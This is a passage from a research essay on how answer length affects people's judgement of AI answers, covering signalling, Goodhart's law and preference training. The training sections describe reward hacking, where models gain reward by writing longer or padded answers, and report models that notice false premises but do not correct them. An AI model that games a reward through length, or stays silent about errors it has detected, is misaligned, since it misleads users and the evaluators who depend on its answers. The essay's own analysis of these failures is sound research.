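*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to study how people judge AI explanations. In its experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The shortest kind gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in a median of 9 words. Depending on the model, short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115.

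People were most confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation, less confident when the explanation was short, and least confident when there was none. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no true difference as if there was one. In the companion experiment, which used ordinary explanations, the probability a model assigned to its own answer was a better guide to whether the answer was right than readers' judgments were, with discrimination of about 0.75 to 0.78 compared with about 0.6.

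Differences in question difficulty can't explain the result, because the model's answer to each question stayed the same whatever the explanation, and each question appeared about equally often with each kind. However, the long explanations also gave more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added reasons.

Most participants also had no expertise in the subjects, which made it hard for them to use the reasons. After judging the model's answer to an exam question, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time across the exam experiments. When the answers differed, the participants were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. A specialist might have used a long explanation to find the flaw in its reasoning.

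Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Much of people's misplaced confidence in these models would be justified in an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time.

They also simulated an assistant that sounds unsure when its confidence is low, by keeping only the judgements in which the tone matched that confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but people's own answers to the exam questions did not. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, though outside an experiment they might look it up.

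Longer answers aren't always more convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether a fictional city should approve a flood-risk budget that experts had recommended. Each person then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant always made the same arguments, but its tone could be plain or warm, and it could tailor its explanations to the person's job or hobbies. Tailoring lengthened the average answer from about 98 words to 119.

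Confidence in the experts fell by 11.5 points out of 100 after the plain answers, and by 4.4 after answers that were tailored but not warm. Answer length did not detectably predict the size of the fall, either in the whole sample or among people who had the same style of assistant.

This is consistent with the result for explanations. A difference of 21 words is small next to the difference between a 9-word statement and a 100-word explanation, and the extra words were analogies and personal references that added no information about the budget. Both results would make sense if people respond to what look like additional reasons and not to length itself. Neither experiment can confirm that, because neither varied length alone. The budget also had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their minds were better off.

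### Which errors people miss

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* tested whether the length of an answer affects how often people catch errors in it. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 ChatGPT outputs, each about a short reasoning puzzle, such as whether a statement depends on a particular assumption. Eight outputs were right. The researchers made the other seven wrong by changing the yes-or-no conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. The table gives the estimated rates, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

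| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right outputs accepted | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

The evidence that medium-length outputs are best is weak. The intervals are wide, and the researchers sorted the 15 outputs into thirds by word count afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. Differences between the groups could therefore come from the puzzles rather than the length. The seven wrong outputs average only two or three per group, so one medium-length output with an obvious mistake could produce much of the difference. The statistical model allowed for some puzzles being harder than others, but with so few puzzles it can't fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

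The outputs also ranged only from 42 to 150 words, so a "long" one would be a short answer from many assistants. The errors were unusual too. One participant remarked that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A wrong answer whose reasoning supports its conclusion would probably be harder to catch, and lengthening it might make it more persuasive.

Catching more errors helps only if people don't also reject too many right answers, so the second row of the table matters as much as the first. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, a person judging at the medium-length rates would accept 77 of the right answers and reject about 3 of the 5 wrong ones, making about 80 correct judgements. Someone who accepted every answer unread would make 95.

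An older study of programmers is a more realistic test, because participants could check what they read. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), researchers labelled 517 of ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and found errors in 52 per cent and unnecessary text in 77 per cent. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, and the human answers 214. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers for up to eight questions, without being told which was which. They had 20 minutes, and could run code and search the web.

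The programmers preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's longer one 65 per cent of the time, and on average rated the human answers more correct, more concise and more useful. But they failed to recognise 39 per cent of the wrong answers, and 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so about 63 per cent of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong if errors had made no difference to the choice. The actual figure of 77 per cent is not clearly higher, because it is based on only about twenty choices. Errors apparently didn't put these programmers off, but there is no good evidence that they favoured wrong answers.

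Seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. That is plausible, although people are often mistaken about what influenced them. The error rates are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT and no longer describe current models.

A fuller answer can also be the better one. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), the researchers compared answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions and preferred ChatGPT's for 97 of them. They judged none of the answers fundamentally wrong, and chose mainly on readability, comprehensiveness and informative descriptions. When both answers work, the one that explains more may well be more useful to a programmer who has to adapt it. For questions about making code more efficient, they preferred ChatGPT's answers only half the time. However,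 nobody in the study had to use the code, so the results show only which answers the researchers preferred.

### What clinicians prefer and what is safe

Doctors are better equipped than most raters to recognise a harmful answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians from more than 28 countries chose between two models' answers to a medical question. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

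The preferred answers tended to be longer. In 5,168 comparisons with complete data, Elhassan and colleagues checked whether the clinician who chose an answer also considered it safer.

| | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, because in 46 per cent of votes the preferred answer was no safer than the other. The same figures support a more favourable view of preference. When a clinician saw any difference in harmlessness, the preferred answer was the safer one about 93 per cent of the time. When there was no difference, the choice had to depend on something else, and it is reasonable to prefer the clearer or more complete of two equally safe answers.

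The more favorable interpretation also has a weakness, because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician may have scored an answer as safer because they liked it, much as the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked irrelevant texts as less factual. Safety scores from people who hadn't made the choice would be a better test.

Safety and accuracy scores predicted the choices about as well as "surface" features did. On a scale of fit from 0 to 1, safety and accuracy reached 0.55, the surface features reached 0.59, and all of them together reached 0.73. But the surface features included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. An answer that omits a warning is both less complete and less safe, so calling completeness a surface feature makes the preference look more superficial than it may be.

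Clinicians gave a negative accuracy score to 49.6 per cent of the longer answers and 24.1 per cent of the shorter ones. The extra words may not have caused the mistakes, because accuracy failures were also more common for long case descriptions (38.7 per cent) than for short ones (23.7 per cent). A complicated case could lead a model both to write more and to get more wrong. The models also answered different mixes of cases, including heart traces that nearly all of them got wrong, so comparing one model's rank with its failure rate is risky.

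The scores record what clinicians thought would be safe. This is more informative than a preference alone, but the data include no patients and no record of anyone's treatment.

### Explanations that help until they are wrong

The clearest benefit to people's decisions appeared in an experiment on fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether difficult claims were true. One group saw only the claim. Three others also saw a ChatGPT paragraph giving a verdict and explaining it, ten Wikipedia passages averaging 188 words each, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

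People shown only the claim judged it correctly 59 per cent of the time. Adding ChatGPT's one-paragraph explanation raised this to 74 per cent, and adding nearly 1,900 words of source passages raised it to 73 per cent. People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. These are averages, and the results were different for the 22 per cent of claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

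| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Showing people the passages along with an explanation raised the average time to 2.7 minutes and gave no detectable improvement over the passages alone.

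The two-sided answer is the most interesting case for the question of length, because the second paragraph adds something the reader can use. It raised accuracy by 21 points when the ordinary explanation was wrong, and lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right. If w is the share of wrong explanations, the longer answer does more good than harm when

21w > 14(1 − w)

which means when w is above 40 per cent. ChatGPT's explanations were wrong about half as often as that, so a reader of these claims was better off with the single paragraph. Current models make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for the shorter answer on ordinary questions. For a question on which models still often fail, or where one mistake is very costly, the second paragraph could be worth reading.

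The experiment doesn't show that explaining a verdict is better than stating it alone, since no group saw only "true" or "false". Some of the gain from 59 to 74 per cent may have come from the verdict itself. Each group had only 16 people. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another, so they were harder to judge than most things people look up.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested what an explanation adds to a forecast. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model explained each forecast in at most 200 words. Such explanations had earlier averaged between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities like coherence. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and they always had the forecast and the underlying data.

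In four of the five tasks, the explanations made no detectable difference to readers' accuracy. For example, when they estimated how far off a forecast was, they chose the right range 41.7 per cent of the time without an explanation and 39.2 per cent with one. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the explanations largely restated data readers already had.

In the remaining task, the researchers corrupted some of the input data and asked readers whether a forecast was reliable. With an explanation, the readers recognised 98 per cent of the reliable forecasts, up from 95 per cent without one, but only 15 per cent of the unreliable ones, down from 30 per cent. The explanations had described the corrupted data as if they made sense.

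The readers were also slightly more confident when given an explanation, even one for a different forecast, though the increase from a mismatched explanation fell just short of statistical significance. So an explanation can be rated highly and still mislead the reader. It remains to be tested whether people would react as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did. Lukassen and colleagues also did not vary the length of the explanations.

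### What forced brevity leaves out

Asking for short answers may not fix the problem of long ones misleading people, because a short answer may leave a mistake in the user's question uncorrected. For example, a camper might ask how much less time an egg needs in the mountains, "since water boils hotter up there". Water boils at a lower temperature there, so the egg needs more time, and a camper who is told "about a minute less" will undercook it.

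Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, reports a test of how models handle false premises, part of a benchmark from Giskard, a company that sells testing of AI systems. *Phare* (2025), the paper that describes the benchmark, treats reinforcing a user's misconceptions as a kind of hallucination, so a model loses marks for going along with a false premise as well as for inventing facts. When told to answer concisely, most of the models did worse, and in the most extreme cases their resistance to hallucination fell by 20 per cent.

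Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal needs space to acknowledge the false premise, say why it is wrong and give the correct information. That is probably right for an elaborate conspiracy theory, but the camper needs only ten words: "It needs more time, because water boils cooler up there." Since a correction can be that short, a model that omits it may be treating the instruction as a sign that the user wants only a direct answer.

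Models also fail to correct people when nobody has asked them to be brief. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises from 21 domains. Models that reliably corrected a premise when asked about it directly often let it pass when it was part of a routine task. Tests of the open models' internals indicated that they had detected the error but still didn't mention it. The framing of a request can therefore suppress a correction even without a length limit, and an instruction to be concise may have a similar effect. If so, developers could ask for short answers that still correct false premises, and check whether the missing corrections return.

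These tests scored what models wrote, not what users went on to believe or do. The same is true of Cahyono's finding that a saved preference for short answers led models to leave out critical points. A camper who gets no correction will probably undercook the egg, but someone who reads a 300-word rebuttal may miss the correction too.

Longer text has sometimes helped people do tasks better. The longest search snippets in Cutrell and Guan's experiment helped people find facts faster, and the two-sided arguments helped crowdworkers who would otherwise have believed a wrong explanation. In both cases, the extra text contained something readers needed for the task.

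### Why a rating comes too early

The benefit of a longer answer is the difference between how well somebody does with it and how well they would have done with the shorter one. When people rate an answer they have just read, as the PRISM participants did, they are predicting that benefit, and they can find out whether they were right only after using the answer.

Even a rating given after breakfast would be incomplete, because the cook knows how the egg turned out but not how it would have turned out with the other answer. Researchers can estimate the difference only by randomly giving comparable people different answers and comparing their results.

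Some raters are good at predicting whether an answer will work. A doctor can recognise a dangerous dose without giving it to anyone, and a programmer can often see that code won't run. Their ratings may be a good substitute for results, but somebody has to check the ratings against results before relying on them. In the programming study, people who had years of experience and could run the code still failed to spot two in five of the wrong answers.

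The experiments on judgement cover a small part of what people ask assistants to do. They tested exam questions, trivia, reasoning puzzles, the truth of short claims and the correctness of programming answers. The researchers chose the questions, and participants mainly judged answers to them. None of these experiments followed people as they carried out instructions, finished work they cared about, or tried to use an explanation a month later. Examples and repetition could help most in those tasks, so leaving them out may make long answers look less useful than they are.

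The experiments also used fairly short texts. Even the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested were much shorter than the average answer on the Arena voting site, so their results may not apply to answers that long.

Collecting more ratings won't make up for missing data on results. If a longer explanation raises people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, it will tend to push their predictions in the same direction. Averaging thousands of votes cancels out random differences between voters, but not this shared error.

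## How a true sign of quality can stop being one

Most people learned to read on human writing, where length and careful wording have often been good guides to quality, partly because writing takes time. An AI assistant can produce a long, tidy text in seconds, so readers who rely on these signs can now misjudge its quality.

### Length in human writing

Wikipedia's volunteers review articles and mark the best ones as "featured". In *Size matters*, Blumenstock (2008) tried to tell featured articles from 9,513 random ones by word count alone. Classifying articles as featured if they had more than 2,000 words was correct 96.3 per cent of the time, and more sophisticated methods did only slightly better.

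The percentage makes the rule look better than it is, because featured articles are rare and calling every article ordinary would also have been right most of the time. Blumenstock also warned that featured status may be a poor measure of quality. The volunteers who award it may like length for the same reasons as everyone else. Still, length was probably a fair sign of quality here. An article usually grows past 2,000 words because people have cared enough to keep adding to it.

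Length is a better sign of quality in some texts than in others. Mudambi and Schuff (2010), in *What Makes a Helpful Review?*, analysed 1,587 Amazon reviews of six products. Shoppers found longer reviews more helpful. The effect was larger for search goods, whose qualities a buyer can check before buying, than for experience goods, which people have to try for themselves. A long review of a printer can list its speed and running costs, while a long review of an album may just contain more of one listener's opinions. But these were shoppers' impressions, so the study doesn't show whether longer reviews led to better purchases.

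The longest dispute is about school and university essays, because a computer can come close to human marks by counting words. Attali and Burstein, who worked on the automated marker e-rater, wrote that scores based on length alone agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, but that such a system is clearly not valid.

Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, tested whether e-rater did any better on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. An early version explained little of the variation in human marks beyond what length already predicted. A later version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it gave more weight to topical content and vocabulary. Human marks reflected more than length too, since they differed among native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese even after the researchers controlled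 for it. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the study also found that human markers responded to qualities that e-rater missed.

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that length predicts marks mainly because the tests are so short. The table gives his figures for how much of the variation in marks is associated with length, and the correlations they imply.

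| Time to write | Share of variation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

For one set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, the share was only 1.7 per cent.

These figures come from different tests, so the time allowed isn't the only thing that varied. A word limit also makes essays similar in length, which lowers the correlation regardless of how markers view length. But Perelman's explanation is plausible. In 25 minutes on an unfamiliar subject, a fluent writer writes more than a struggling one, so length is a sign of fluency. Almost anyone can fill the page in three days, so length is then a weaker sign.

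### Why effort made writing informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an action can be evidence of ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Galdin and Silbert (2025) apply this idea to job applications in *Making Talk Cheap*.

Suppose a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $5. A good programmer understands the job quickly and can write the letter in $3 worth of time. A weaker programmer has to puzzle over the job description and needs $8 worth. Only the good programmer will write one, so the employer can infer something about ability from the letter even if it never mentions ability. If software then cuts the cost to ten cents for both, both will send tailored letters and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

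The letter has to cost the better applicant less. If it cost each of them $3, both would write one, and if it cost each of them $8, neither would.

The same reasoning applies to the useful egg answer. The sentence about mountains is a sign of knowledge when a person writes it, but a language model can add it for a fraction of a cent. Cheap writing makes length weaker evidence about the writer, but the correct information about mountains is just as useful to a camper.

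### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert tested the argument on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18, mostly for how well it fitted the job. The researchers removed the points for fit from any letter that was almost identical to another by the same person.

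Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half reading a job description and writing an application letter. Those who spent longer tended to write letters that fitted the job better, and freelancers whose letters fitted better were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scoring three points higher for fit was associated with about a five-percentage-point higher chance of doing so.

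In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote the letter with one click. Letters written with it averaged 155 words and scored 11.9, compared with 89 words and 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. By 2024, a letter's score no longer predicted whether the person would do the job well. The time people spent on a letter still predicted this about as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the tool, the ones that took longer fitted the job slightly less well.

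Employers gave less weight to a letter's score after ChatGPT's release. Before it, raising the score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67. In 2024, the same increase was equivalent to a price cut of $14.85.

Polish alone seems to have been worth little even before ChatGPT. Some of the points were for general qualities, such as correct English, a professional tone and relevant experience. Employers showed no detectable willingness to pay for these, though they did pay for evidence that the applicant had read the job description. That makes sense, because a freelancer could paste one polished letter into a hundred applications.

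To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market before ChatGPT as if letters revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This is a worst case, since real letters kept some of their influence.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how the tool's arrival affected applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same website. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52 per cent. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which those were, so applicants who wrote good letters themselves gained less from the effort.

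Employers relied more on the site's reputation scores, which summarise a freelancer's past work. The correlation between these scores and being contacted rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, though they followed the market for only five months after the launch. Employers may have coped because they could use work histories instead, though newcomers have none. A rater who compares two anonymous AI answers has no such history to check and can judge only the text.

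Letters still differed in some useful ways. Most people sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing. When people spent longer editing than they usually did, they were more likely to get a job offer, which is consistent with editing improving a draft in ways that employers could see.

*Labor market signals*, a study accepted for publication in 2026, reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. The improvements didn't lead to more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

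### Complex prose in scientific papers

In science, the link between complex prose and quality seems to have reversed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined more than a quarter of a million papers written since 2023. They measured the complexity of the prose by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality.

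Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted, even though AI-assisted papers had more complex prose on average. The same reversal appeared with promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. These scores are a useful check because they don't depend on how long a journal takes to publish.

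Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Reviewers may have recognised the style and marked the papers down for it. The researchers also detected AI use from word patterns in abstracts, which probably misses heavily edited text. Their AI-assisted group may therefore over-represent authors who left the model's wording alone, and those authors may also have been less careful with their research.

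Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers.

Complex prose now takes less effort to write, which explains why it would stop being a sign of good research, but not why it would become a sign of weak research. A simple calculation can illustrate how that could happen if authors with weaker results rely on AI more.

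### Picking the longest of sixteen answers

Suppose sixteen people independently answer the same question. Length and quality both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. On average, the longest of the sixteen answers will be about 1.77 standard deviations longer than a typical one. Its expected quality is

gain in quality = correlation × gain in length = 0.5 × 1.77 ≈ 0.88

so the longest answer will be about 0.88 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect judge who picked the best answer would gain 1.77. Choosing by length alone therefore achieves half of what a perfect judge could, without anyone reading a word.

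Now suppose an assistant pads a typical answer until it is 1.77 standard deviations longer. It is then as long as the longest human answer, but its quality hasn't improved. If the padding takes effort to read, the answer is slightly worse.

If the sixteen people all pad their answers with the same number of words, their order by length stays the same and length is as good a sign of quality as before, although everybody has more to read. If some people pad more than others, length becomes a weaker sign.

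| Padding | Correlation of length with quality | Gain from picking the longest |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for everyone | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Random, varying as much as the original lengths | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Random, varying three times as much | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| One standard deviation more for each standard deviation of lower quality | −0.50 | −0.88 |

In the last row, the people with the worst answers pad the most, and the longest answer is now worse than average. Something similar may have happened with scientific papers if authors with weaker results left more of the writing to AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' data can't confirm this because the data include no measure of each paper's quality before the author used AI.

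### Four ways a measure can fail

These are examples of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

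Regressional Goodhart happens whenever someone selects by an imperfect measure. The longest of sixteen answers is long partly because it is good and partly because its writer is wordy, so its quality is less exceptional than its length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is often not the best player. Some loss of quality is unavoidable when selecting by any imperfect measure.

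It is also fairly harmless. In the calculation without padding, picking the longest of 100 answers would raise quality by about 1.25, compared with 0.88 for the longest of sixteen. The gain in quality is still only half the gain in length, but choosing from more answers keeps improving quality.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure reaches values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the illustrative model of a lookup, the net benefit rises from 3.8 for a five-word answer to 9.0 for a 39-word answer, but is only 4.0 at 300 words. Someone who had seen only answers of 5 to 39 words would wrongly conclude that longer is always better.

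Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure or its causes, and the action breaks the link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases, which correspond to three ways of getting longer answers about eggs:

- A developer could teach a model more about cooking. This improves both length and quality, but once every model knows the subject, the remaining differences in length say less about which answer is best.
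- A developer could tell the model to make ten points whatever the question. Good answers used to be long because their writers had many points to make, but now the number of points is fixed and length no longer depends on how much there is to say.
- A developer could have the model add filler. This changes only the length, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

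Padding is the third case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody else with different aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a freelancer who wants the job has a reason to send a letter that looks more thoughtful than it is, and a developer who wants a high place on a voting site has a reason to make its AI's answers look better than they are.

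The four types often occur together, and preference training can involve all of them, even if the developer would rather have short answers.

How bad the result is depends partly on how far the measure can get from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Such gaps are rare among human writers because few people will type a thousand words of filler in answer to a simple question, but a language model can easily do so.

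### What happened when researchers trained for length

In the best-known experiments on length in preference training, published in 2023, Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a small model even then, and three sets of preference comparisons. The first contained answers to general questions, judged by people. The second contained answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, with votes from the site's users. The third contained conversations in which a language model had been told to write both a better and a worse reply.

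They first measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each band. For the general questions, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by about 0.02 within bands, so only 2.0 per cent of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared. The figure was 27.2 per cent for the conversations and 53.4 per cent for the technical questions, where answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

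The 2.0 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because training made the answers to general questions so much longer that few length bands contained many from both before and after. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the answers grew less and 15.1 per cent of the gain remained, though the gain was much smaller. The 2.0 per cent figure also describes only the reward model's scores. Longer answers could have earned some of those points with useful information, so the figure doesn't mean that 98 per cent of the improvement was padding.

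The data only slightly favoured longer answers, which had won 55.7 per cent of the comparisons for general questions. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Many of the other comparisons were hard to learn from, and the reward model's confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when they were wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite other research in which training greatly amplified a small preference for length in the data.

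Singhal and colleagues then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The formula scored answers to general questions by length alone, with a target of 156 tokens. An answer of 156 tokens scored 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5.

They also tried having the starting model write eight answers and keeping the longest, which required no further training. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, with the method's average answer length in tokens in brackets.

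| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Trained on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did almost exactly as well as training on the reward model. This suggests, but does not prove, that the reward model had learned only to count words and that the judges were fooled by long answers.

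The last row shows that this conclusion is too simple. For general questions, the longest of eight answers had 141 tokens but did no better than an ordinary answer, while the model trained on length alone won 56 per cent of the time with only 118 tokens. The same happened with conversations, though not with technical questions. If the judges had simply preferred length, the longest answers should have won more often. Training for length must also have changed the answers' content or style.

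This is the opposite of the calculation with sixteen people, in which picking the longest answer helped and making an answer longer didn't. In that case, the writers who knew more tended to write longer answers. Eight answers from the same model can't differ in length for that reason, and the longest may just be the one that rambled most.

It is less clear why training for length improved the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving too far from the starting model was responsible. A model that repeated itself endlessly would incur a large penalty, so it may have been easier to lengthen answers by describing things more fully. When they removed the penalty, answers to general questions grew to 167 tokens but won only 53 per cent of the time, and answers in conversations grew to 163 tokens but won only 51 per cent of the time. These results fit their explanation,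 although they didn't test it directly.

If they are right, rewarding a crude measure produces padding only when adding filler is an easier way to raise the measure than saying more.

The judges in this experiment were all OpenAI models imitating human annotators, on 500 prompts for each set. Singhal and colleagues warned that these models might have their own preference for length. People might have ranked the four methods differently.

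### Length in newer training runs

Training still makes answers longer when nothing prevents it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models gain reward without improving, lists exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports an experiment similar to Singhal and colleagues', but with Qwen3-8B, a much more capable model of similar size. Standard training increased the model's average answer on a test of chat quality from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8. That improvement was comparable to or larger than the one from standard training, so the extra thousand or so tokens were apparently unnecessary.

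That result also shows that preference training can improve answers a great deal without making them longer, which readers of the older experiments could miss. The judge in this test was also a language model, but a bias towards length would have led it to favour the longer answers.

Judging answers by a checklist instead of general preferences doesn't necessarily help. Lamparth and colleagues describe a training run in which criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact or a warning, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Longer answers met more of these criteria. They weren't more likely to meet the criteria requiring something to be absent, but those carried too little weight to offset the advantage. A checklist for an answer about cooking eggs might give points for mentioning egg size, altitude and starting temperature, but none for stopping once the cook knows enough.

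A reward can also start out accurate and become misleading as the model changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to write like experts. Both learn a reward from the experts' answers, but one then leaves it fixed, while the other keeps updating it as the model's answers change.

With the fixed reward, the model's answers differed more and more in length from the experts' answers, and they eventually received higher rewards than the experts' did. By the last measurement, the gap in length was five to seven times as large as with the updated reward. In direct comparisons, the model trained with the updated reward won 84.2 per cent of the time.

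The experts' answers really were longer than the model's early ones, and the fixed reward gave points for that length. It kept giving more points for longer answers even after the model's answers had become longer than the experts'. An updated reward can still give points for length, as long as the points stop increasing beyond the lengths the experts would have written.

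## What changes in style from model to model reveal

Answers on the Arena voting site roughly doubled in length between mid-2024 and mid-2025. This is an example of style drift, a steady change in the length, formatting or tone of answers from one model release to the next. Developers may have been giving people more of what they want, or training may have pushed models towards features that earn high scores without helping anyone.

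### Longer, bolder and more cheerful

Caoui measured the change in two samples of votes, one from June to August 2024 and the other from April to July 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold passages per answer | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bullet points per answer | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Answers with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |

Bold type and bullet points increased faster than the length of the text, so an answer in 2025 had about 45 per cent more of each per word. Assertive answers also became more common and tentative ones rarer.

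Newer models tended to write longer answers, even after Caoui controlled for topic and date. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put a table in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their answers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24 per cent, but Anthropic's models rarely used one. OpenAI's newer models used simpler words than its older ones, while Anthropic's newer models used more complex words. Answers from OpenAI, Google and Meta models became more upbeat, with phrases such as "That's a great question!", but the tone of Anthropic's hardly changed.

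The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. YapBench found only a weak trend towards surplus text, and OpenAI's May update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer overlong answers.

### Whether the questions changed

People may have started asking questions that need longer answers. Requests for practical guidance rose from 10 to 19 per cent of the English prompts in Caoui's samples, while requests for writing fell from 23 to 14 per cent. But even if guidance answers were three times as long as the others, their larger share would have made the average answer only about 15 per cent longer.

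Prompts may also have become harder within each topic. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a substantial increase in prompts that the site classes as hard, to 37 per cent of recent prompts. However, the site had also changed the model that classifies them. In its own tests, the new classifier caught 60 per cent of hard prompts and the old one 49 per cent. Allowing for false alarms, the new classifier would label about 20 per cent more prompts as hard even if the prompts had stayed the same.

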